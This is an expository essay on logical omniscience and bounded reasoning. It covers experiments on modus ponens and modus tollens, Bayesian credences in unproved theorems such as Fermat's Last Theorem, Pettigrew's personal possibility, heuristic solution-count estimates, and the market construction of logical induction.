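| The number is not 3 | The letter is not A (modus tollens) | Yes | 41–81% |
| The number is 3 | The letter is A | No | 23–75% |
| The letter is not A | The number is not 3 | No | 17–73% |

People accept modus ponens most often, as the theories of small steps would predict. They find modus tollens harder, although it has depth 0 and takes only one rule application if R contains it. Acceptance rates for modus tollens also overlap with those for the two fallacies, so we cannot tell from these rates which inferences are valid.

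Whether people apply even modus ponens depends on the content of the premises. In an experiment Byrne published in 1989, participants read that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has an essay to write. About 96 per cent concluded that she would study late. When Byrne added that she will study late in the library if the library stays open, the figure fell to 38 per cent. The participants were probably being sensible, since the extra sentence reminds a reader that the library may be closed. But both original premises remained, so a measure based only on logical form would predict no change.

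According to Lance Rips's theory of mental proof, people have a small stock of mental rules and try to link premises to conclusion by a short proof, making temporary assumptions where necessary. They have no separate rule for modus tollens. Given "If the letter is A, the number is 3" and "The number is not 3", they have to suppose that the letter is A, infer that the number is 3, notice that this contradicts the second premise, and reject the supposition. These extra steps would explain why modus tollens is harder than modus ponens.

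Rips tested the theory in 1983 by giving 36 people 32 valid propositional arguments, mixed with invalid ones, and asking whether each conclusion had to be true. They accepted only about half of the valid arguments. Rips assumed that each rule is available to a person with a certain probability on any given occasion, and that she accepts an argument if the rules she needs are available. The predicted acceptance rates correlated with the observed ones at about 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Rips estimated the probabilities from the same answers, so the high correlation is weaker evidence for the theory than a successful prediction of new answers would be. Still, it shows that a handful of rules, with different probabilities, can account for most of the differences in difficulty between the arguments.

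Rips also drew support from a memory experiment by Sandra Marcus. People who had read a proof remembered a line less well if it depended on a temporary assumption than if the proof asserted it outright. This result gives some independent support to counting assumptions, as D'Agostino and colleagues do, although modus tollens requires no assumptions under their measure and one in Rips's theory.

Philip Johnson-Laird thinks that people reason mainly with mental models rather than mental proofs. On his account, they imagine the situations in which the premises are true and check whether the conclusion holds in them, so an inference is hard when they have to keep several situations in mind. Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, remarks that most researchers, apparently even Johnson-Laird, now accept that people use both models and proofs. If so, no single list of rules will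 explain how hard every inference is.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak built such facts into a theory of rationality. He argued in his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality* that a rational person must make some, but not all, of the useful inferences open to her. Which ones we can expect depends on a "feasibility ordering", which ranks inferences by how hard they are for a certain kind of reasoner. For human beings, modus ponens would be near the easy end, and the inference from the Peano axioms to FLT would be far too hard to blame anyone for missing.

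Cherniak also used a calculation to argue that perfect consistency is too much to ask. Suppose a computer tests a set of beliefs for consistency with a truth table, checking each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. In twenty billion years, it could handle at most 138 logically independent beliefs. There are other methods, but Cook's theorem gives a reason to doubt that any of them is always fast.

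Anthia Solaki, Francesco Berto and Sonja Smets turned the idea of an ordering into a formal logic in "The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking" (2019). Applying a rule uses up cognitive capacity, possibly in several resources such as time and memory. Each person has a limited capacity and can apply a rule only if enough of it is left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that modus ponens uses 1 unit, modus tollens uses 3, and a reasoner has 10. She can use modus ponens ten times, or modus tollens three times and modus ponens once. Any derivation of FLT would exhaust her capacity long before the end, while the concertgoer's inference uses almost none of it.

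This improves on a plain count of steps, since experiments can help to set how much capacity each step uses. But it also makes the impossibility depend on the capacity available in a single stretch of thinking, whereas real mathematicians write down their results and return to them after resting. A modeller would have to restore their capacity from time to time, and would then need to explain why they still don't deduce everything.

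### How mathematicians manage long proofs

Long proofs are also risky, because small chances of error add up. Avigad calculates that a reader with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step has less than a 2 per cent chance of correctly judging a 400-step formal derivation. Even simple results in number theory can take thousands of steps in axiomatic set theory, so by this calculation nobody should trust the proof of FLT or much of the rest of mathematics.

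Avigad accepts the usual view that an ordinary proof is correct only if a formal derivation corresponds to it, but he denies that mathematicians check proofs by going through anything like that derivation. They write proofs so that readers have less to process, can spot errors easily and have more than one route to the same result.

Reasoning by analogy can reduce the work. Every positive integer factors into primes in only one way, apart from the order of the factors. The same is true, in a suitable sense, of the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. A reader who knows the proof for positive integers needs to check only the steps where the two kinds of number differ, such as division with a remainder.

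Stating a lemma in its general form helps expose mistakes. If an author uses the rule (ab)ⁿ = aⁿbⁿ in an abstract setting, an experienced reader will immediately think of structures where ab and ba differ and the rule fails. She can see that something is wrong without checking the derivation.

If a mathematician knows three independent proofs of a claim, each with a 25 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 64. This calculation is optimistic, since mathematicians with the same training may overlook the same errors, but having several proofs does make a result less dependent on any one of them. The law of quadratic reciprocity, a central theorem of number theory, has more than two hundred published proofs.

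Dividing a proof into lemmas also means that when one fails, someone can often repair it without changing the rest. The reasons for believing a theorem can therefore survive an error that invalidates the formal derivation. Wiles and Taylor, for example, closed the gap in the proof of FLT without abandoning the overall plan.

This changes what counts as a step for an expert. A number theorist who knows the theorem can take "every elliptic curve of this kind is modular" as one line of an argument. A student with the same logical rules and the same memory might need months to get as far. Training has given the expert larger units, each of which she or someone else has already broken down into smaller ones, but it has not made her faster at modus ponens.

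### The unit step

Each of these measures counts in units that the modeller chooses. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis choose the inference rules for each version of step logic, Bjerring and Skipper leave R open, and Artemov and Kuznets start from whatever axioms and rules their system has. If the modeller includes the Fermat rule, deriving FLT takes only a few rule applications and no argument by cases, so its justification term is also short.

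Human beings do not reason with the rule, which is a reason to leave it out for them. But that fact about us does not settle what justifies a unit step, the question that divided Schechter, Berry and Dogramaci. Experiments would not settle it either. If psychologists among Schechter's aliens ran the tests that Evans, Newstead and Byrne reviewed, they would find that nearly everyone accepts the Fermat rule, and they would assign it the same low level of effort that Solaki, Berto and Smets would assign to modus ponens.

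## Probabilities for unproved mathematical statements

A number theorist in 1990 could not deduce FLT from the Peano axioms, but she could have been nearly certain that it was true and much less sure that anyone would prove it in her lifetime. Measures of deductive effort show only that the theorem was out of her reach. To describe her opinions, we need credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Bayesians hold that rational credences obey the laws of probability, but the standard form of their theory implies that she should already have been certain of FLT.

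### Certainty from the laws of probability

Let c(A) be a person's credence in A. Under the laws of probability, no credence is below 0, every logical truth has credence 1, and c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

If A entails B, then A and not-B cannot both be true, so c(A or not-B) = c(A) + c(not-B), which cannot be more than 1. Since "B or not-B" is a logical truth, c(not-B) = 1 − c(B). Therefore c(A) ≤ c(B), which means a person should never be less confident of a consequence than of the premise it follows from.

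Let A be the conjunction of the axioms used in a derivation of FLT from PA, assuming one exists. Anyone certain of A must be certain of FLT, and anyone 90 per cent confident of A must be at least 90 per cent confident of FLT. As in Hintikka's logic, the length of the derivation makes no difference.

The theory also implies that neither Wiles's proof nor anything mathematicians discovered earlier could have made a coherent thinker more confident of FLT. When a Bayesian learns E, her new credence in a hypothesis H is c(H and E) divided by c(E), a rule called conditionalization. If c(H) is already 1, as it is when H is FLT, it stays at 1.

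One could reply that the number theorist really did have credence 1 in FLT. In the 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz points out that "credence" is a theoretical term, so we cannot simply observe that people lack credence 1 in some necessary truths. We observe people saying they don't know the twelfth digit of pi, complaining about their change when they have miscounted it, and making stupid moves at chess. Someone who ascribes credence 1 to them has to explain this behaviour in another way.

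### The cost of a digit

Leonard Savage, who helped found the modern theory of personal probability, raised the problem himself in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). His example is a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, which would "really be wasteful if the cost of computation were more than the prize".

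Suppose a ticket costs $2 and pays $10 if a certain digit of pi is a 7. A coherent thinker who knows the definition of pi has credence 1 or 0 that it is. An ordinary person who hasn't calculated the digit has no reason to favour any of the ten possibilities, so she values the ticket at $1 and declines it. If she calculated the digit first, she would have a one in ten chance of finding that the ticket wins, buying it and gaining $8. The calculation is therefore worth 80 cents to her. If she values the time and effort it takes at more than that, she is better off not doing it.

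The statistician I. J. Good allowed probabilities to change through thinking alone. A chess player's confidence that White can force a win may rise or fall as she analyses the position, although the rules and the position already settle the answer. Good kept the laws of probability but required equivalent statements to have the same probability only once the thinker has seen that they are equivalent. In 1990 nobody had seen that "if the axioms are true, so is Fermat's Last Theorem" was equivalent to "if it is raining, it is raining", so on Good's view the two could have different probabilities.

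### Sure losses

Bayesians defend the standard laws of probability with the Dutch book argument. It assumes that a person with credence p in a statement should pay any amount less than p × $100 for a ticket that pays $100 if the statement is true. If she has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not, she should pay $59 for a ticket on each. She then spends $118 and gets back $100, so she loses $18 whether or not it rains.

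A similar argument seems to show that the number theorist should have been certain that the axioms entail FLT. Suppose she has credence 0.9 in the long conditional "if the axioms are true, so is FLT", and therefore 0.1 in its negation. She should be willing to pay $9 for a ticket that pays $100 if the negation is true. But the negation is a contradiction, so she is sure to lose her $9.

However, a bookmaker in 1990 could not have known that this ticket was worthless without knowing that the axioms entail FLT. For all he knew, he might have had to pay out $100. We do not call people irrational because someone who knows yesterday's football results could win money from them, and it is unclear why the logical case should be different. Ian Hacking made this reply in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967), though he thought a bookmaker who knew no more than the bettor could still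 expose faults in her reasoning.

The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that this requires too little, as Skipper and Bjerring report in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*. He pointed out that if a person has not noticed that her credences conflict, a bookmaker on her level need not have noticed either. She then counts as rational however obvious the conflict is.

Defenders of the Dutch book argument can also make it without assuming a bookmaker. David Christensen treats a sure loss as a symptom of a defect in the credences, which is present even if nobody offers the bets. The defect is that, by those credences, a collection of bets is fair even though logic guarantees that it will lose money.

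A related argument is based on accuracy instead of money. One common measure of a credence's inaccuracy is the square of its distance from 1 if the statement is true, or from 0 if it is false. The long conditional is true in every logically possible world, so in all of them a credence of 0.9 has an inaccuracy of 0.01, while a credence of 1 has none.

### What a thinker has not ruled out

Both arguments compare options across a set of possible worlds, so their conclusions depend on which worlds we include. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops Hacking's proposal that we should include the "personally possible" worlds, meaning those the thinker has not yet ruled out by experience, reasoning or any other mental activity. If we included only the actual world, every choice that turned out badly would be irrational. Pettigrew thinks including only logically possible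 worlds is a milder form of the same mistake, since a person may not have reasoned long enough to rule out the logically impossible ones.

In 1990, a world where the axioms are true and FLT is false was still personally possible for the number theorist. In that world, a credence of 1 in the long conditional has an inaccuracy of 1, while a credence of 0.9 has an inaccuracy of 0.81, so the higher credence is no longer more accurate in every relevant world. The ticket also pays out in that world, so the loss is no longer sure.

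Pettigrew replaces the standard laws with the requirement that a person's credences can be obtained by giving her personally possible worlds weights that add up to 1. Her credence in a statement is then the total weight of the worlds where it is true.

The history of FLT shows how this works. Let M be the claim that all the elliptic curves in a class that includes Frey's are modular. Before Ribet's theorem of 1986, a number theorist might have given these invented weights to the four combinations:

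| | FLT true | FLT false |
|---|---|---|
| M true | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| M false | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Her credence in M is 0.6 and her credence in FLT is 0.8. Ribet's theorem rules out the possibility that M is true and FLT is false. She removes its weight of 0.1 and divides the remaining weights by 0.9 so that they add up to 1 again. Her credence in FLT rises to about 0.89, and her credence in M falls to about 0.56. Once Wiles proves M, her credence in both rises to 1. She can therefore respond to each advance without being logically omniscient.

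If she has credences only in M and in FLT, more than one set of four weights gives 0.6 and 0.8. Depending on which set she uses, learning Ribet's theorem could leave her credence in FLT at 0.8 or raise it as far as 1. Pettigrew's updating rule, which he calls superconditionalization, requires only that some suitable set of weights reproduce both her old credences and her planned new ones.

Dogramaci worried that a rule of this kind is empty, because for any statement there might be somebody who has not ruled out that it is false. Pettigrew answers that each person must be certain of some statements, even though there may be none that everyone must be certain of. He has taught logic for years and has often proved that "if p then q" entails "if not q then not p", so it would be irrational for him to be only half confident of it.

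Another objection is that a statement might be true in all of a person's personally possible worlds without her realising it. Pettigrew says this cannot happen, because the person can only have excluded the other worlds through her own thinking. But someone could write each step of a long proof on a separate card, such as "if lines 3 and 7 are true, so is line 9", and shuffle the cards. A careful reader who accepts the axioms could check every card and find nothing wrong, without noticing that the cards form a proof. Together, the cards rule out every world where the last line is false, so Pettigrew's rule requires her to be certain of that line even though she has not put the steps together.

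### When ignorance is a fault

Hacking imposed no logical rules on personal possibility, not even closure under modus ponens. A person who had never thought about anything could therefore be coherent. Hacking accepted that he could no longer use the Dutch book argument as a club to force people to reason, but suggested that "there may be a better club to hand".

The alternative is a theorem Good published in 1967. Suppose a person must choose between several options and can first get some information at no cost. If she will conditionalize on what she learns, she expects to choose at least as well with the information as without it, and better if it might change her choice. Pettigrew extends this result to thinking. A person should work out a logical question whenever the expected improvement in her decisions, or in the accuracy of her credences, exceeds the cost of the work. In the digit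 example, this expected improvement is 80 cents.

This test gives sensible results for both easy and hard deductions. A competent person should be certain that if neither A nor B is true, then A is not true, because working this out takes almost no effort. A student who has just learned truth tables need not be certain of Peirce's law before she has filled in the table. No number theorist in 1990 was at fault for not deriving FLT, since the work would have taken years with no guarantee of success. Pettigrew can reach these results without drawing a line between obvious and hidden contradictions.

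But deciding whether a calculation is worth doing also takes thought. Savage had asked whether allowing for the cost of thinking "would entail paradox". A person can apply Pettigrew's test once she has estimated the calculation's benefits and costs, but if she first had to decide whether each estimate was worth making, she would never start.

Pettigrew's account also provides little basis for criticizing Schechter's aliens. He suggests, as one option, that a thinker rules out a world when a reliable mental process excludes it. The Fermat rule is a perfectly reliable process, so on this option the aliens have ruled out every world where FLT is false and ought to be certain of the theorem, while human beings ought not to have been certain in 1990. The aliens differ from us in how they come to rule out worlds, which Pettigrew deliberately leaves open.

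### Entailments as discoveries

Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal arose from a puzzle about the evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory explains the shift, and people took this as strong support for it. But they were already certain of the shift, and a Bayesian cannot become more confident in a theory by learning evidence they are already certain of.

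Garber answers that Einstein instead learned that the theory entails the shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that his credence was 0.2 that the theory was true and entailed the shift, 0.1 that it was true and did not, 0.2 that it was false and entailed the shift, and 0.5 that it was false and did not. His credence in the theory was then 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. When he learned of the entailment, it rose to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5.

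Garber treats "A entails B" as a simple statement with no logical structure, so that people can be uncertain of it. They assign credences only to the statements that matter to a particular problem and to combinations of them formed with "and", "or", "not" and "if". A number theorist in 1990 could then be certain of the Peano axioms and have any credence between 0 and 1 that the axioms entail Fermat's Last Theorem.

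Garber still requires perfect knowledge of the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Eells replied that even a small stock of statements yields logical truths too complicated for anyone to recognise. The derivation of FLT illustrates this. If its only rule of inference is modus ponens, the theorem follows from its axioms by the logic of "if" alone. Garber's theory would therefore require a reasoner to be certain of FLT if all the lines of the derivation were among the statements relevant to her problem and she were certain of its axioms, including the logical ones. This would hold even if she had not put the lines in order.

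Haim Gaifman's 2004 theory also restricts the logic. A person's credences must obey the laws of probability over a limited set of sentences, and only deductions that stay within that set count. If the number theorist has considered the axioms and FLT but not the long series of statements in between, she can be certain of the axioms and still doubt the theorem.

Skipper and Bjerring object to Garber's approach on grounds that also apply to Gaifman's. In their view, people fall short of omniscience because they have limited resources for reasoning, not because they use a restricted language. A number theorist might well have considered thousands of the proof's statements about elliptic curves and still have been unable to link them.

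### Credence after some steps

Skipper and Bjerring therefore extend their logic of n-step reasoning to credences. A person's credence in q is the total probability of the worlds, including impossible worlds, that contain q. Her credence in q after n steps is the total probability of the worlds from which she can derive q in at most n applications of her rules.

Suppose a reasoner assigns a total probability of 0.3 to worlds containing q, and 0.6 to worlds containing p and "if p then q" but not q. Nothing in the remaining worlds leads to q. Her credence in q is 0.3, but one use of modus ponens can raise it to 0.9. She adds q to the worlds where it follows in one step and leaves the probabilities of the worlds unchanged.

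A weaker rule replaces the rule that credence never drops from a premise to its consequence. If B follows from A in n steps, a person with credence 0.8 in A can reach a credence of at least 0.8 in B after n steps of reasoning. Until she does that reasoning, her credence in B can be anything. The number theorist can therefore be certain of the axioms and still doubt Fermat's Last Theorem. The concertgoer can quickly become as confident of her conclusion as she is of her premises taken together.

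The theory's rules allow the number theorist to assign FLT a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01 before she has a proof, and so do the theories of Hacking, Garber and Gaifman. They all allow uncertainty about mathematics but leave the choice of number to her judgement. Logical induction and formal heuristic estimators are attempts to explain more fully how a reasoner could arrive at such numbers.

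### Omniscience as an ideal

Some philosophers accept that nobody can be logically omniscient but keep omniscience as an ideal. Christensen argues that a standard can be correct even if no human can meet it, and that people who fall short of it need not be blameworthy. We can judge one person's credences to be closer to perfect rationality than another's without supposing that either could reach it.

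Smithies argued in 2015 that ideal rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about empirical matters. The number theorist could not be expected to know the results of experiments she had not seen. But on his view everyone has conclusive reason to believe each logical truth, whether or not they are clever enough to use it. He can therefore criticise a thinker who jumps to certainty that the axioms entail FLT, because she has a reason for her certainty but does not base it on that reason.

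Pettigrew reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. A thinker with unlimited time, memory and computing power would give up nothing by acquiring logical knowledge, so by Good's theorem she should always acquire it. She would still have to give something up to run experiments. This supports logical omniscience for such a thinker, but it gives no reason for anyone else to treat her credences as a target.

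A limited reasoner who simply copies one of a perfect reasoner's credences may end up worse off than before, so those credences are an ideal but not a target. Suppose a number theorist in 1990 had raised her credence in Fermat's Last Theorem from 0.9 to 1 on a hunch. She would have moved closer to the ideal, but most people would say that she had become less rational.

Christensen himself later described a conflict within the ideal. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem without error, then gets strong evidence that someone has given her a drug that causes undetectable errors in reasoning. It seems she should become less confident of the theorem. But the theorem follows from her axioms, so coherence requires her to stay as confident of it as she is of them. Even a thinker who never made logical mistakes could get misleading evidence that she did. If she should respect that evidence, perfect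 rationality cannot simply be certainty about every logical truth.

### Evidence before the proof

Mathematicians in 1990 had good reasons to believe FLT. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Kummer found tests that prove the theorem for particular prime exponents, and mathematicians later ran improved versions on computers. Samuel Wagstaff covered the primes up to 125,000 in the 1970s, and others reached four million by 1993. For each of these exponents, the proof rules out all positive integers x, y and z, however large.

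Other results came close to proving the theorem. In 1983 Gerd Faltings proved that for each exponent above 3 there are at most finitely many solutions in which x, y and z have no common factor. Two years later, Andrew Granville and Roger Heath-Brown independently showed that the exponents for which FLT fails, if any, make up a vanishingly small share of all exponents.

Mazur (2012), in *Is it plausible?*, calls this pattern of support "reasoning from consequence". If A implies B, learning that B is true makes A more plausible. By the laws of probability, the new credence in A is c(A) divided by c(B). If a number theorist has credence 0.5 in FLT and 0.6 that it holds for all exponents up to four million, confirming the latter raises her credence in FLT to about 0.83. If she had already been 99 per cent sure of the latter, her credence in FLT would hardly change. This agrees with Mazur's remark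 that surprising consequences count for more. The calculation only makes sense for someone who is not logically omniscient, since a logically omniscient thinker already has credence 1 in FLT.

Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, gives a simple reply to the worry that checking cases never provides much support because infinitely many always remain. If each new case adds at least a little confidence, then confidence must approach some limit as the checked cases accumulate, because it cannot exceed 1. All but a tiny part of the increase must therefore come from some finite initial stretch of cases. The argument does not establish how long that stretch is, so four million exponents might be only a small part of it.

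Paseau's main example is Goldbach's conjecture, which computers have confirmed for even numbers up to about 4 × 10¹⁸. These early cases carry extra weight as evidence because larger even numbers tend to have more ways of being written as a sum of two primes. By a rough estimate, a typical even number below two million already has about 2,600 ways. If the conjecture failed anywhere, one would therefore expect it to fail among small numbers.

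He goes further and argues that evidence of this kind can sometimes give knowledge without a proof. He reviews well-known accounts of knowledge and finds that each either allows such knowledge or does not apply to mathematics, though he does not present this as a decisive argument. Some of the accounts also allow too much. Robert Nozick's condition is that the person would not believe the statement if it were false. A mathematical truth could not have been false, and a conditional with an impossible supposition is usually counted as true, so every belief in a mathematical truth meets this condition, just as every such belief is safe in the simple sense.

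### How many solutions to expect

A simple calculation also supports FLT. Fix an exponent n and consider the pairs x and y whose larger member is N. There are about N of them. The sum xⁿ + yⁿ is at least as large as Nⁿ, and near Nⁿ the gap between one nth power and the next is about nNⁿ⁻¹. If the sums fall at random, each has a chance of about 1/(nNⁿ⁻¹) of being an nth power. Multiplying by the N pairs gives an expected 1/(nNⁿ⁻²) solutions at size N. Adding this up for every N from 2 upwards gives the expected total:

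| Exponent | Expected solutions at size N | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | Infinite, growing steadily with N |
| 3 | 1/(3N) | Infinite, growing very slowly |
| 4 | 1/(4N²) | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1/(5N³) | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1/(10N⁸) | 0.0004 |

The expected number of solutions for all exponents from 4 upwards is about 0.22. If solutions occurred independently, the chance that there were none would be about 80 per cent. So before doing any number theory, a person could be fairly confident of Fermat's Last Theorem for exponents above 3.

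Ruling out some cases makes the expected number of solutions much smaller. Fermat's proof for n = 4 removes most of the 0.22. Ruling out solutions where x and y are at most 100 as well lowers the expected number for exponents of 5 or more to about one in 100,000. By 1993 the theorem had been proved for every exponent divisible by 4 or by an odd prime below four million. For the remaining exponents, the expected number of solutions is below one in 10 to the power of 1.2 million.

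That much confidence would be absurd, because the estimate assumes that the sums behave like random numbers. Mazur describes the method as assuming that we know all the relevant structure and that the rest is random. One easily found piece of structure is that multiplying x, y and z by the same number turns any solution into another, so a single solution would produce infinitely many. Mazur therefore counts only solutions with no common factor, which removes about two-fifths of the pairs and leaves the pattern in the table unchanged. But nobody can account for structure they have missed. If the number theorist thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that some undiscovered structure produces solutions, she should be no more than 99 per cent sure of FLT.

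The estimate can be wrong, as it is for exponent 3. It predicts between four and five solutions with x and y up to a million, and infinitely many altogether, but Euler proved that there are none. His argument, like Fermat's for n = 4, constructs a smaller solution from any supposed solution, and positive integers cannot keep getting smaller forever. The random model does not include this relation between solutions. Replacing z³ by 9z³ changes the estimate only by a constant factor, but x³ + y³ = 9z³ has infinitely many solutions without a common factor, starting with 1³ + 2³ = 9 × 1³.

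Euler conjectured that for n greater than 2, it takes at least n positive nth powers to sum to another nth power. The case n = 3 is Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. In 1966, L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin used a computer to find a counterexample for fifth powers.

Under the random model, Euler's conjecture for fifth powers should be false, but counterexamples should be very hard to find. About N³/6 sets of four numbers have N as their largest member, and the chance that the fifth powers of a given set add up to a fifth power is about 1/(5N⁴). The expected number of solutions at size N is therefore about 1/(30N). The total over all sizes grows without limit, but does not reach 1 until N is in the trillions. Lander and Parkin's counterexample is far smaller than this estimate suggests, since the largest of its four numbers is 133. Fermat's equation for cubes is a similar borderline case, with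 an expected number also proportional to 1/N, but it has no solutions.

Mazur adds that the method could never have led anyone to a statement as precise as FLT. For exponents above 3, it suggests only finitely many solutions without a common factor. To conclude that there are none, one has to rely on the small totals and on checking.

### High credence and inference

If a number theorist became 99 per cent confident of FLT for these reasons, her premises included the results of computer calculations and the assumption that sums of powers behave roughly at random, so she did not infer it from the Peano axioms. If she had discovered a bug in the programs or unexpected structure in the equation, she would have become less confident of FLT without doubting any of the axioms. Someone who has followed a proof can be as confident of its conclusion as of the axioms and her own checking.

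A number theorist's evidence for FLT need not have been equally good evidence that first-order PA entails it. If Fermat's equation had a solution, PA could prove this by calculation and so refute FLT. A number theorist who thought that PA could neither prove nor refute FLT would therefore have had to conclude that it was true. She could have been nearly certain of the theorem and still have doubted that the axioms entail it, but then she could not sensibly have claimed to be inferring it from them.

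In 1990, a thinker who found the step from the axioms to FLT obvious might have had the same credence in the theorem as the number theorist, 0.99. The laws of probability, even in Hacking's weaker form, constrain how a person's credences fit together and how they should change. If the two women's other credences also agree, these laws give no reason to prefer either woman's credence in FLT. But the number theorist can point to computer calculations, partial results and an estimate whose assumptions she can examine, while the other woman can point only to the axioms and to how obvious the theorem seems to her.

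## Logical induction and other computable models

The laws of probability let a number theorist in 1990 assign almost any credence to FLT. Researchers in agent foundations, a field that studies idealised reasoners and decision-makers as part of AI safety, have looked for stricter rules that a computer program could follow.

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein explained why they wanted such rules in a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Someone can know a program and its language without knowing what the program will output. Soares and Fallenstein argue in the abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that nobody can build highly reliable artificial reasoners without a better theory of this kind of ignorance. Their *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists logical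 uncertainty among the problems of designing reliable agents.

FairBot, a program that plays a game in which each side can read the other's code, is a simple example of an agent that needs such a theory. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and in a time-limited search it either finds a proof or does not. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as a way for such a program to gradually become more confident while it is still searching for a proof.

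MIRI's researchers wanted credences to respect logical relationships before anyone has proved the statements involved. For example, the credences in two incompatible statements should not add up to more than 1. They also wanted credences to follow statistical patterns, so that a reasoner who cannot compute a remote digit of pi gives a probability of about 10 per cent that it is a 7. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that they had achieved each aim separately but found it difficult to combine them, which logical induction does.

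### Prices for sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats credences as prices on a stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.9 in Fermat's Last Theorem corresponds to a price of 90 cents.

New theorems reach the market through a deductive process, a program that adds a finite number of sentences to a list each "day", or round of computation. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. If PA proves FLT and the shortest proof has a billion characters, FLT joins the list on day one billion.

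Each day the market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and traders respond with orders. A trader is a program that must compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. For example, a trader limited to n² operations can perform a million on day 1,000. Traders may sell shares they do not own, which commits them to paying $1 per share if the sentence is true. Their orders can depend on all prices so far, including today's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price never causes a sudden jump in an order.

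Garrabrant and colleagues need to value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true. They consider every way of labelling all sentences true or false that agrees with the list so far and obeys the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if". They call each of these labellings a world. Many worlds are impossible. For example, a world may make "every number has property F" true and "7 has property F" false until the process lists a sentence that connects the two.

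A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all worlds not yet ruled out on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the process lists the sentence on day 4. After day 3 the trader has spent $1.50, and its shares are still worthless in some worlds. From day 4, each share is worth $1 in every remaining world. The trader's net worth is $2 after four days and $50 after 100, and it keeps growing. The trader never risked more than $1.50, so it exploits this market.

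A trader can also exploit a market without waiting for anyone to prove or refute the sentences it trades. Let M again be the claim that all the elliptic curves in a class that includes Frey's are modular. Suppose the market always prices M at 60 cents and FLT at 50 cents. Each day a trader sells one share of M and buys one share of FLT, which leaves it with 10 cents in cash. The day's trades then have these values:

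| World | FLT share | M share sold | Cash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M true, FLT true | $1.00 | −$1.00 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| M false, FLT true | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.10 | $1.10 |
| M false, FLT false | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| M true, FLT false | $0.00 | −$1.00 | $0.10 | −$0.90 |

Once the process lists Ribet's result that M implies FLT, no remaining world makes M true and FLT false. If the trader starts then, it gains at least 10 cents a day without risk. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep FLT 10 cents cheaper than M forever, even if the process never lists M or FLT.

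A simpler market would pay out only when the process lists a sentence. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that the price of a share in such a market would be the probability that its sentence is proved. A share in a sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute would be worth nothing, and so would a share in its negation. Valuing shares by worlds instead makes the two prices add up to $1 in the long run, because exactly one of the two sentences is true in every world.

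The rule against exploitation is a weaker form of the Dutch book argument. Hacking imagined a bookmaker who knows no more logic than the bettor. Here the traders play the bookmaker's role, and they are limited by computing time instead of knowledge. A market can misprice a theorem for a long time and still satisfy the rule if no fast trader can repeatedly profit from such mistakes.

### How to build the market

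Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such prices for any deductive process. Their construction has three parts.

The first part gives each trader a budget. The program pairs every computer program with every polynomial time limit, which covers every polynomial-time trader. For each trader and each whole number b, it creates a version that cannot lose more than b dollars. If an order could, in some remaining world, lose more than the trader has left, the program scales the order down.

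The second part combines these traders into one firm. The version of trader k with budget b gets weight 1/2^(k+b), and on day n the firm includes only the first n traders. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too. Its share of that trader's profits would grow without limit, while its other traders together could never lose more than $2.

The third part finds prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Suppose only two traders place orders on a sentence. At a price of p dollars, one with weight 1/2 orders 0.8 − p shares, and one with weight 1/4 orders 0.4 − p, where a negative order is a sale. Their weighted orders cancel when p is 2/3, or about 67 cents. If the trader that values the sentence at 40 cents loses money on other sentences, its budget shrinks its orders, and the price moves towards 80 cents.

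To price many sentences at once, the program applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to a rule that raises the price of every sentence the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of every sentence it wants to sell, keeping all prices between zero and $1. Because the traders' orders vary continuously with the prices, the theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at zero, so it cannot profit in any world.

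Without continuity there might be no such prices. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today". A trader that buys it at any price below 50 cents and sells it at any other price trades at every price. If its orders have to change continuously from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it doesn't trade.

The program searches for rational prices that are close enough to the fixed point for the firm to gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. The firm then gains less than $1 over all days, so it does not exploit the market. Therefore, no polynomial-time trader does either.

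### Convergence and patterns

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If the price of FLT kept falling below 40 cents and then rising above 60, a trader could exploit the market by buying a share after each fall and selling it after each rise. It would make at least 20 cents on each round trip and never hold more than one share.

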